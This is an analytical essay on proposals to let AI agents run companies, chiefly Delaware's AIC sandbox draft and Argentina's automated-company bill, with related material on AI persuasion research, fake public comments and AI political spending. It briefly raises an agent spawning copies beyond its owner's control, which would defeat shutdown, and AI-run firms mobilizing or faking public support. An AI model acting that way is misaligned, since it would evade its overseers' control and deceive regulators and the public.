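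However, the draft also requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. With $2 million in claims against it, the shop is far below that standard. Read literally, this rule would make the owner add enough to cover the claims, which would remove most of the protection of limited liability. But another clause protects the owner from the company's debts even "by way of contribution". A court would have to decide which clause prevails. Legislators could resolve the conflict with one sentence, and their choice would probably matter more to an injured cyclist than anything else in the draft.

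During the trial, an AIC may test its business only with "counterparties", a term that again covers entities and excludes individuals, so the shop could sell cables to a bicycle store but not to the cyclist. Before dealing with the store, the shop would have to disclose who owns it, that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, that the liability shield applies, and where to complain. The store could then ask for a lower price, demand insurance or buy elsewhere. A cyclist who later bought the cables from the store would have no right to these disclosures.

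### What the agent knew and intended

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. To prove fraud, for example, a plaintiff usually must show that the defendant knew a statement was false. A company run by software could argue that its manager has no mind and so knew nothing.

The draft deals with this through two presumptions. The first is that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. The second is that the agent intended everything it did or told others to do, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. A presumption normally stands unless the other side disproves it, so a plaintiff would not have to prove that a machine can know or intend things before arguing the facts of the case.

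The presumption about knowledge could reach very far, because a modern language model has trained on a large part of the public internet and can derive a great deal from it. The agent in Anthropic's office shop was ready to sign an illegal contract for onions, but it could presumably have described the 1958 ban if asked. An AIC managed by that agent would have trouble pleading ignorance of the ban, whereas a human manager who had never heard of it could honestly say so.

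Neither presumption applies to the owner. The presumptions make it easier to win a case against the AIC, whose money may run out, but to get past the shield a plaintiff still has to show what the owner knew or should have known. The owner also has to summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training in the operating agreement. A plaintiff who obtained the agreement could use it as evidence of what the owner understood about the agent, but the draft does not require anyone to publish it.

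### The committee and its powers

A committee with ten voting members would decide which companies enter the sandbox. Four would hold seats because of their office: the Secretary of State (the chair), the Attorney General, the state's chief justice and the head of its AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two AI specialists, and the Secretary would appoint two more members. Four legislators could attend but not vote. The governor and the Secretary could dismiss the people they appoint. Together with the Secretary, these six appointees would hold seven of the ten votes. The current Secretary, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, is one of the proposal's main promoters.

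An applicant has to list every law, regulation or licensing requirement that it wants to avoid, and the committee can waive any of them for the length of the test. However, the agency that administers a rule can block the waiver, and the applicant remains subject to criminal law, consumer protection law and claims for damages. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, though it can take longer. Two members of the group that prepared the proposal told Spotlight Delaware they could not foresee which rules companies would ask to have waived, so the legislature would be granting a power to suspend laws without knowing which ones.

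The committee's use of this power would also be hard to challenge. The draft exempts the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act and bars any other appeal. A rejected applicant could not go to court, and a competitor who still had to follow a rule could not contest a waiver, except perhaps on constitutional grounds. The Secretary of State, or a designee, would run the sandbox day to day and could suspend an AIC or order it dissolved at once. The owner could appeal that order only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs.

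Disputes over an AIC's transactions would go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, which hears cases without a jury. A creditor or the Attorney General could ask the same court to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or breaking the law.

Each applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when the test ends, or sooner if officials suspend it. It must also describe how it would stop unauthorized activity in an emergency. This is more than any state requires of an AI-run LLC today, but the draft does not require applicants to demonstrate that they can shut the agent down. The committee, which has to judge whether each applicant's plan is good enough, could insist on a demonstration. Without one, an owner might honestly believe that turning off one agent would be enough, and be wrong because that agent had started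 others on computers the owner does not control.

The state could inspect an AIC's records at any time, and the owner would have to keep them for two years after the test. The public would see much less, because records that companies submit to the sandbox's officials would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies this exemption as the proposal's main transparency problem. Committee members would have to keep the records confidential, though officials could share them with other regulators, auditors and grand juries.

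The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and no test could last more than 24 months. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it, and the state could take up to six of those months to open the sandbox. If it took all six, the final report might not arrive until after the act had expired. The committee could publish interim reports but would not have to. Legislators who wanted good evidence before deciding on a permanent law would need to change this timetable.

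### How the Delaware draft came about

Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution in July 2025 that asked the state's AI Commission to draft a law for an AI sandbox by January 2026. The state's announcement, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), claims interest from "top tech firms on the West Coast" but names none. The resolution's supporters included the minority whips of both legislative chambers. Their support could matter later because the draft law imposes a new tax and so needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber.

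Soon after the signing, Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an AI agent could probably raise money or buy companies but could not form an LLC, because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. She asked whether the state should let AI agents form LLCs, and admitted that officials had far more questions than answers.

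In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox project, which was already nine months old. The commission's sandbox committee presented its draft that June.

The next month Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, argued for the new kind of company in *Fortune*. Norm Ai sells AI agents for legal and compliance work. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) disclose that Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership to develop the framework for businesses that want to take part. Norm Ai (2026) announced the partnership the same day. In 2023 Nay had co-written an essay in *Science* arguing that the laws of several states did not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company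 with no person in charge.

Delaware has a strong financial reason to create new kinds of company. Companies incorporated there pay the state more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Elon Musk and others have been attacking its reputation as a good place to incorporate. At a June meeting, Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

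The trial itself would raise almost no money. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so Delaware would need 20,000 of them to increase its income from companies by 1 percent. Any substantial revenue would have to come from a permanent form that companies could use in large numbers. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she hopes to move the AIC statute out of the sandbox and into ordinary state law if the tests go well. Splitting the draft in two would make that easy, because the legislature could let the sandbox expire and keep the rest.

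On October 26 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent Meyer a letter about the proposal, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he was concerned that owners and investors could escape liability and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Congress could therefore preempt Delaware, much as states preempted city rules on ride-hailing. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer is due to lose the chairmanship in January, when Democrats take control of the House, and it is unclear whether they will continue the inquiry.

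Quinn confirmed on November 19 that the proposal was still a draft. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who helped prepare it, had said in June that the legislature would not consider it until 2027.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina's proposal is part of a much larger government plan to replace the company law in force since 1972. Ministries including those of Justice and Deregulation drew up the bill, according to El Día's *Reforma en la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that officials combined it with a low corporate tax rate and a promise to leave AI itself unregulated, to attract technology investors.

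The bill covers two kinds of company that could depend heavily on software. "Automated companies" could use AI to carry out tasks and make management decisions. The bill would also recognize DAOs, as Wyoming did in 2021, and let them operate wholly or partly by themselves. Milei promoted the idea as the "non-human corporation", which could sign contracts and own assets and would not need human shareholders.

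But even the DAO, the most autonomous version, would need several people. It would need a human legal representative to sign anything that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. Where money-laundering rules apply, it would also need a human compliance officer. Lawyers who analyzed the bill called these requirements its "human floor" and noted that a director who sets up or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what the system does.

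These duties do not make any one person answerable for the company throughout its life. The representative has to sign documents, not pay debts. The promoter has to pay, but apparently only for obligations from the company's formation. If an Argentine version of the bicycle parts shop sold bad cables three years after it was formed, an injured cyclist would have to show that a director had set up or supervised the AI badly. That director might be hard to find in a company with no shareholders and hardly any staff.

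Delaware's draft handles this problem more simply by requiring one owner to keep the company funded for as long as it exists. If there is no owner, the company closes. However, the draft shields that owner from liability, while Argentina's promoter starts without that protection.

### The Senate hearings and the government's retreat

The bill went first to the Senate's General Legislation committee, whose chair, Nadia Márquez, belongs to Milei's party. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, was due to present the reform at the first hearing, on June 24 (ANR, *El Senado debate la reforma de sociedades para crear empresas*, 2026). He told the senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). He may be right, but no country has enough of these companies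 to provide evidence either way.

The committee was supposed to meet again a week later, but the bill stalled for nearly seven weeks. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the governing party revived it on August 11 despite criticism of Sturzenegger's plans.

Twelve people spoke that day, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, agreed that the 1972 law needed changing but opposed the bill that would replace it. He said the bill would turn companies into a trap that let rich people get richer without being held responsible for anything. He objected more to limited liability in general than to AI. Matías Álvarez, the head of the government's financial intelligence unit, replied that the bill kept and strengthened the country's defenses against money laundering.

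Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, made the economic case. He told the senators that many Argentine founders had to leave the country because the laws of Delaware or Silicon Valley suited modern business better, and that more would leave unless Argentina adopted similar rules. The argument has some force, since people do form companies abroad for legal reasons, but it supports modernizing company law as a whole. Delaware does not yet have AI-run companies, so they cannot be what attracted founders there.

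Within days the government backed down on its most radical idea. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on August 20 that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, had announced that every automated company would need someone responsible for it, and that she wanted this responsibility to be much stronger than in the original bill. El Día concluded that the change would rule out companies with no human participation.

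That conclusion depends on wording the government had not settled. Bullrich once referred to "physical" responsible persons, meaning human beings. She also said that a company's management would need at least one legal person qualified to control the automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. If a company is enough, an automated company could name a second company as the responsible party, and an injured person would have to find out who was behind it. Delaware's proposal has the same weakness, since every AIC in its sandbox would belong to an entity, but officials there would at least collect the names of the people involved.

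Criticism continued after Bullrich's promise. In late September, experts told the Spanish news agency EFE that the bill was an unprecedented leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). EFE still described it as a bill then, but it is unclear how far it had moved through Congress by December or whether the text now includes Bullrich's changes.

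### Does a legal form make AI easier to hold responsible?

Supporters of both proposals believe it does. Milei argued on social media that regulators could deal more easily with a named legal structure than with software operating in the shadows of existing law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez similarly write that a legal identity makes an autonomous system "legible to law", because it gives courts a definite target for damages. They also think a ban would fail, since the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

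The historian Yuval Noah Harari disagrees. He argues that company law exists partly to prevent gaps in liability, and that removing a clearly accountable person from a company's decisions creates one. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Other critics point out that the threat of prosecution restrains human executives but has little effect on an algorithm.

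Suleyman's objection applies better to Milei's slogans than to Delaware's draft. Under the draft, the legal person is the AIC, and the agent only manages it. The draft defines "person" to include an AI agent, but only where the text refers to the manager. This lets the statute's general rules apply to a software manager but gives the agent no rights against anybody. An agent could not own the company or keep its profits.

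Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. The comparison is attractive for a politician who wants to be first, because the company was an early and very profitable experiment with a new legal form. Harari replied that the company's most consequential act was to burn down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, after which it ruled the region as a private empire. The company built its capital, Batavia, on the site, which is now Jakarta. Harari warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia" instead of a financial center.

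The company in Harari's example had human directors, whom Dutch tax collectors had threatened with prison over unpaid duties only eight years before Jayakarta burned. Officials at home could find the people in charge, but that did not help the people of Jayakarta, who were months away by ship and had no court to turn to. The example therefore does not show that a human director prevents harm. It does count against Milei's claim, because a legal form that was clear in Amsterdam did not make the company answerable to the people it hurt. Accountability also requires someone willing and able to enforce the law where the damage happens.

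Whether the AIC would be an improvement depends on what it replaces. It would be much easier to hold responsible than an anonymous program that trades through a cryptocurrency account. But most AI-run firms today are ordinary companies with an owner, and the AIC's advantage over them is less clear. An AIC would have a recognizable name, a public record of its owner, a required amount of capital and a log of what its agent did, none of which an AI-run LLC needs. In exchange, the AIC's owner would get somewhat stronger protection from liability and perhaps some waivers.

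Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind Delaware's draft, said that AI agents are already making transactions and that no party is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. He mentioned that Morgan Stanley lets them onto its stock trading platforms. His claim overstates the accountability gap, since an agent trading there acts for a customer with an account. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and that required no new type of company. The gap is real when a firm's owner can't be found, but such a firm would not apply to the sandbox.

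Joining would be voluntary, which is the main weakness in the case for the AIC. In 1844 Britain made registration compulsory for new companies with many shareholders, so dishonest founders could not lawfully avoid disclosure. In Delaware, a founder who dislikes the AIC's capital requirement or inspections could form an LLC instead and let an AI agent run it without telling the state. The sandbox would probably attract careful companies that want legal certainty, and some that want a particular rule waived. Officials could learn a good deal about those companies, but little about the ones LoPucki worried about.

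### Who is changing the rules?

As far as the public record shows, AI-run firms did not start either proposal. ClawBank used Ohio's existing law for its agents' companies. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. The documents Comer requested on the industry's involvement might show whether one did.

Vendors have a bigger part. Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal work, leads the partnership working out how businesses would use the AIC. It could expect customers if thousands of AICs had to log their actions and follow a new statute. Its chief executive was already making the case two years before Delaware's resolution. But the state presented Norm Ai as a partner only after the draft had appeared, and the principal drafter came from a corporate law firm. Such firms also stand to gain, as lawyers did when the LLC spread.

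Governments have done most to advance these proposals so far. The governor, the Secretary of State and the AI Commission promoted the idea in Delaware, as did the president and his deregulation minister in Argentina. Delaware sells charters to companies, while Argentina offers them low taxes and light regulation to attract investment. Heredia Querro's warning about founders leaving for Delaware shows that at least some Argentines see the two governments as competitors.

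Pollman and Barry's definition of a regulatory entrepreneur fits Delaware surprisingly well, since changing the law is a significant part of how the state makes money. Uber, however, built a service that people used every week and then asked for a law to protect it. New Jersey, too, rewrote its corporation law in the 1890s for trusts that were already huge and needed a legal form. Delaware is designing the AIC before it has such customers, so a legislator who votes against the AIC in 2027 will not take anything away from anyone.

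## Who would campaign for an AI-run firm?

Uber's riders and DraftKings' customers pressed officials to protect services they already used. Today's AI-run firms are too small to have such a following. But people have campaigned to save an AI model, and AI companies' backers spent heavily on the 2026 elections. AI-run firms might one day attract similar supporters, or use AI to fake them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

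On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for almost 15 months. Within hours, thousands of users were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI let paying users choose the old model again within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

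*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28 percent against 15), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

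*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from the campaign, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Among posts that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, and 42 percent wanted it to restore or keep GPT-4o. These figures are rough, because Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has only partly checked the results. Wu had no category for demands for a new law. The users were mainly addressing OpenAI, which could meet their demands without any change in the law.

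The second campaign was larger, but it failed. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Posting peaked around the retirement date, but OpenAI went ahead. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent was probably several hundred thousand people, close to the half million New York customers DraftKings cited in 2015. But these users lived all over the world, so even if they had turned to politics, few could have voted for any one official.

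These users defended a product against the company that made it. If an AI-run firm sold a companion, its customers might defend the firm too, because a regulator who closed the firm would also be taking away the companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says economic dependence on AI could also create popular opposition to restricting it. Customers of the AI-run bicycle parts shop would have less reason to defend it, since they could easily buy parts elsewhere.

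### Persuading customers to act

An AI agent could also ask customers for help, and experiments suggest it would be good at this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after chatting with a model that was trying to persuade them. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Conversations with two of the models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

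The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but they also tended to make more false ones in those settings. In the most persuasive combinations, the estimated effect was 16 points and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Changing people's minds is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do the latter with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. That would suit a firm trying to mobilize its users, because it mostly needs people who already like it to act.

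AI was also more persuasive than professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm. They shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The advantage over debaters disappeared when the models had to write as briefly and slowly as people do.

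All these participants were paid to take part, so it is unclear how many people would talk politics with an AI for free. An AI-run firm might have less trouble getting people's attention, because its customers already talk to its agent. The agent could settle a refund and then ask the customer to write to a state senator. It could also answer the customer's doubts, which Uber's app could not do when it showed riders a petition.

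### Fake and AI-assisted public comments

A firm without enough real supporters could fake them, which was possible even before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some websites' traffic over others'. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names. The commission's majority already favored repeal, so the fake comments probably changed little.

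Such comments may have mattered more in Southern California. In June 2025 the region's air regulator voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments, but it received over 20,000 against these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted by Government Technology, quotes agency insiders who thought the comments almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, also took credit for the result, though he had a commercial reason to do so. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue.

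AI may not have written any of these comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using it in this campaign. It is also unknown how many of the comments were fake. The agency contacted 172 of the people named as senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

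State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate the Southern California comments (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026). Other campaigns have used similar methods. In the Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails that air regulators had received in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules on gas water heaters. In Knoxville, Tennessee, a nonprofit that uses AI to rally public support helped the surveillance camera company Flock (Sledge, *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, 2026).

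### How agencies detect and discount fake support

Federal agencies have some legal protection against floods of comments. They must respond to the significant points in the comments, but they do not have to count how many people raise each one. A million copies of one argument should therefore carry no more weight than a single copy. This protection works best when officials have to justify their decision to a court, but an elected official who wants to know what voters think will still notice 20,000 emails.

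Fake comments have become harder to detect. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao identified more than a million comments against net neutrality that used one template with different synonyms. Looking for a shared template doesn't work when a language model writes every comment from scratch. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments, and the people he tested could not distinguish them from real ones.

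Agencies can still look for other signs. Staff in Southern California noticed that one CiviClick address had sent several messages under different names. Another email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that his staff had written. The agency is considering a secure website for comments. Checking everyone's identity would stop most impersonation but would also discourage some real people from commenting.

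If an AI-run firm faked its support, officials might have trouble proving it. Much of what is known about Uber's political methods comes from a lobbyist who leaked its documents, and an AI-run firm might not employ anyone who could do the same. Its agent's records could be just as revealing, but someone would need the legal power to demand them.

### The AI industry's election spending

The largest network of AI political committees, Leading the Future, tries to block state AI rules. Its backers include an OpenAI executive and Andreessen Horowitz, which also funded Fairshake. Anthropic supports its main opponent, Public First, which favors regulation. Together the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

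They spent $21.3 million of this for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Bores said afterward that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, which Leading the Future probably did not intend.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI committees changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties. The network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

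The AI committees lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of the two groups' money came from crypto, though, so the count is weak evidence about AI committees.

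Leading the Future represents people who build or invest in AI, whose interests differ from those of AI-run firms. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the committees' aims include punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules. An AI-run firm would be more concerned with getting a charter, a bank account and limited liability. Developers might support some of this, because AI-run firms would be their customers.

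They could disagree about who pays when something goes wrong. If the bicycle parts shop has no money and the law shields its owner, an injured cyclist's lawyer will probably consider suing the company that developed the agent. A developer with billions of dollars might therefore prefer a law that keeps the owner responsible. Companies that sell services to AI-run firms, as Norm Ai hopes to do in Delaware, have a more direct reason to lobby for such firms.

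### Votes and political money

Neither an AI agent nor a company can vote in American state or federal elections, because states reserve those elections for adult citizens. A few small Delaware towns have let companies that own property there vote in town elections, but a person has to cast the ballot.

Companies can spend money on politics, however, and federal campaign-finance law does not seem to require a person to make the decision. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United*, a corporation has been able to spend as much as it likes on its own advertisements for or against a candidate. It can also give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, but it cannot give anything to a federal candidate's campaign.

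The rules on an LLC's political donations depend on how it is taxed. If it has a single human owner and has not chosen to pay tax as a corporation, its donations to candidates count as the owner's. An agent that gave too much could therefore put the owner over the legal limit without the owner knowing. Delaware's draft gives an AIC no power to act outside the business its founder described, so a court might have to decide whether a political donation falls within a business such as selling bicycle parts.

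Two other laws fit AI agents poorly. Foreign nationals may not take part in a company's decisions about American election spending, but it is unclear how this applies to an agent that runs on a foreign company's model. Federal law also defines a lobbyist as an individual paid by a client, so an agent that emailed every office in Congress might not have to register.

For now, AI-run firms have too little money for these gaps to matter much. The AI committees spent almost 4,000 times as much on one primary as the AI-run café in Stockholm took in during its first few weeks.

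### The public mood

Americans were wary of AI well before the midterms. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. Neither poll covered AI-run firms, and people may dislike AI in general but still buy from a cheap shop that uses it.

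By November 2026 this unease was affecting elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to AI data centers helped decide important races as Democrats won Congress. Voters who were angry about data centers might not care about an AI-run online shop, since it does not put a data center next to anyone's house. But a legislator who votes to create AI-run companies would have to explain that vote to them. Idaho and Utah had already denied AI legal personhood when the public was paying much less attention.

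Opponents of AI-run firms would also be easier to organize than supporters. Shop workers and managers could see these firms as a threat to their jobs, and some already belong to unions, as did the hotel workers who helped defeat Airbnb in New York. Customers would have little reason to campaign for the firms if all they gained was a slightly lower price on items like brake cables.

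## What the cases share, and where AI-run firms differ

A large following did not reliably change the law. Uber, Napster and the online poker sites all had one, but only Uber won in most of the United States. The table compares ten cases, including failures. The last column lists which of Pollman and Barry's nine conditions were missing: fast growth, contact with users, mass appeal, money, light penalties, state or local rules, decisions by politicians, unpopular rules, and a startup with no older business to protect. Those entries are judgments, since Pollman and Barry did not score the cases this way.

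| Case | Rule in the way | How it entered | Scale when officials acted | Mobilized / opposed | Change in law | What firms conceded | Time | Conditions missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British unincorporated companies | Bubble Act | Used trusts instead of charters | Probably 882 in England by 1845 | Nobody / South Sea Company | Repeal in 1825, registration in 1844 | Directors' names, audits, reports (new companies) | 124 years from ban to registration | Most, though politicians decided |
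| Limited liability company | Double tax or unlimited liability | Asked a state for a new form | One oil company | Lawyers and accountants / almost nobody | A statute in every state | A filing and fees | 19 years | Mass appeal; tax officials made the key decision |
| Uber and Lyft (US) | Taxi licenses | Operated first | Almost 12,000 cars added in New York by 2015 | Riders and drivers / taxi owners, some cities | New legal category; states overrode cities | Permits, insurance, driver checks, trip data | 15 months in California, five years for 48 states | None |
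| Airbnb (San Francisco, New York) | Bans on short rentals | Operated first | 22,000 New York listings in 2023 | Hosts and guests / tenants, hotel workers | Legal in San Francisco; New York enforced its limits | Host registration, tax collection | Six years in San Francisco; no win in New York | In New York, mass appeal among local voters |
| Coinbase | Securities registration | State licenses, unregistered tokens | Largest US exchange | Token owners, donors / SEC, some Democrats, banks | SEC dropped its case and changed its position | Nothing in the dismissal; it already published accounts | 21 months from lawsuit to dismissal | Mass appeal, state or local rules, decisions by politicians |
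| Napster | Copyright | Operated first | Six months old when sued | Users / record companies | None | Blocked songs under court order | Offline after 25 months | Light penalties, state or local rules, decisions by politicians |
| Online poker | Gambling and payment laws | Operated from abroad | Millions of players | Players / prosecutors | Licenses in a few states | Licenses, large payments | Seven years from the 2006 law to three legal states | Light penalties, state or local rules, decisions by politicians |
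| Libra | Financial regulators' approval | Announced its plans first | No users | Nobody / finance officials, senators | None | A simpler currency, a license application | Abandoned after 31 months | Existing users, state or local rules, startup |
| 23andMe | Approval of medical devices | Sold tests first | Almost 500,000 customers | Nobody / FDA | New FDA categories | Studies the FDA wanted | 15 months from order to first approval | State or local rules, decisions by politicians |
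| Kalshi | State gambling licenses | Federal license, then sports contracts | Two months into sports | Trade group, CFTC / states, tribes | Undecided | Left Utah; its trade group backed fees and age checks in New York | Almost two years so far | Decisions by politicians; light penalties in Utah |

Napster and the poker sites lacked the same three conditions, which supports Pollman and Barry's account. Coinbase and 23andMe complicate it, because both faced federal agencies and still got new rules. 23andMe did the studies its regulator wanted, and Coinbase's regulator got new leaders after an election. A following seems to matter most to a firm that defies officials who answer to voters. Ten well-known cases can't show how much each condition improves a firm's chances.

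### What firms gave in return for recognition

When a government accepted a new kind of firm, it usually required the firm to register, disclose information or name someone responsible. British companies had to name their directors in 1844, ride-hailing companies had to get permits and report on their trips, and stablecoin issuers have to publish their reserves. A government has to find a firm to tax or inspect it, and legislators who approve a new kind of business want someone to hold responsible if it goes wrong. Firms therefore often got the rules changed in exchange for letting people see what they did and who was responsible.

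The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill offers AI-run companies a similar bargain. The liability shield would come with capital and disclosure requirements. An AIC's owner, or someone the owner authorizes, would also have to sign the company's filings and affirm under penalty of perjury that they are accurate. Anyone who lost money by relying on a false filing could sue those responsible for it who knew it was false.

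Arbel and colleagues propose a stricter bargain, the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run but identifiable people would have to own. When an agent signed a contract or spent money, the action would count as the company's only if the agent used the company's digital certificate. If the AI-run bicycle parts shop were an A-corp, an injured cyclist could trace the order for the bad cables to the shop's owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so they also consider making the form compulsory.

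Some cases do not fit this pattern. Video recorder makers won at the Supreme Court in 1984, and Federal Express got air cargo deregulated in 1977, apparently without promising new disclosures. A judge who finds that existing law allows a business has little reason to attach terms, and deregulation removes rules instead of adding them. But these were ordinary companies whose managers anyone could identify, so they had less to disclose.

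The LLC is a more important exception, because AI-run firms can already use it. States wanted the filing fees and asked for little else, and in many states an LLC's owners can keep their names private. Under the SEC's 2026 position, a crypto token is actually more likely to escape securities law if no manager controls its network.

It is also hard to tell how much of the disclosure the new firms accepted in exchange for changes to the rules. Taxi companies and banks register and report too, so a firm that had followed the existing rules from the start would also have had to disclose a lot. The new firms often won a form of disclosure that suited their business. California, for example, required each ride-hailing company, but not each driver, to get a permit.

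### How the conditions apply to AI-run firms

AI-run firms could grow faster than any company in the table. Barry and Pollman give an advertising agency as an example of a business that can't grow quickly, but one run by AI agents could do custom work for 10,000 clients, since it would need more computing time but few extra staff. Its owner could also copy the whole firm, including its prompts and supplier lists, and open the copy under another name the same day. Uber's growth already looked fast to regulators, even though it had to recruit a driver for each car. It put almost 12,000 more cars on New York's streets in four years, while the city had added only about 1,000 taxi medallions in 75 years.

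An AI-run firm can also choose its jurisdiction more freely. In 2014, when Portland's officials would not let Uber operate there, the company opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. The mayor said this had put pressure on the city to follow. An online firm doesn't need to be near its customers, so it can register in the state with the most favorable laws and sell in every state, although each customer's state can still enforce its own consumer and licensing laws. Delaware's draft would let the sandbox committee make agreements with regulators elsewhere to let AICs operate in their jurisdictions. But the draft would slow copying, because an owner would have to apply separately for each new use of AI it wanted to test.

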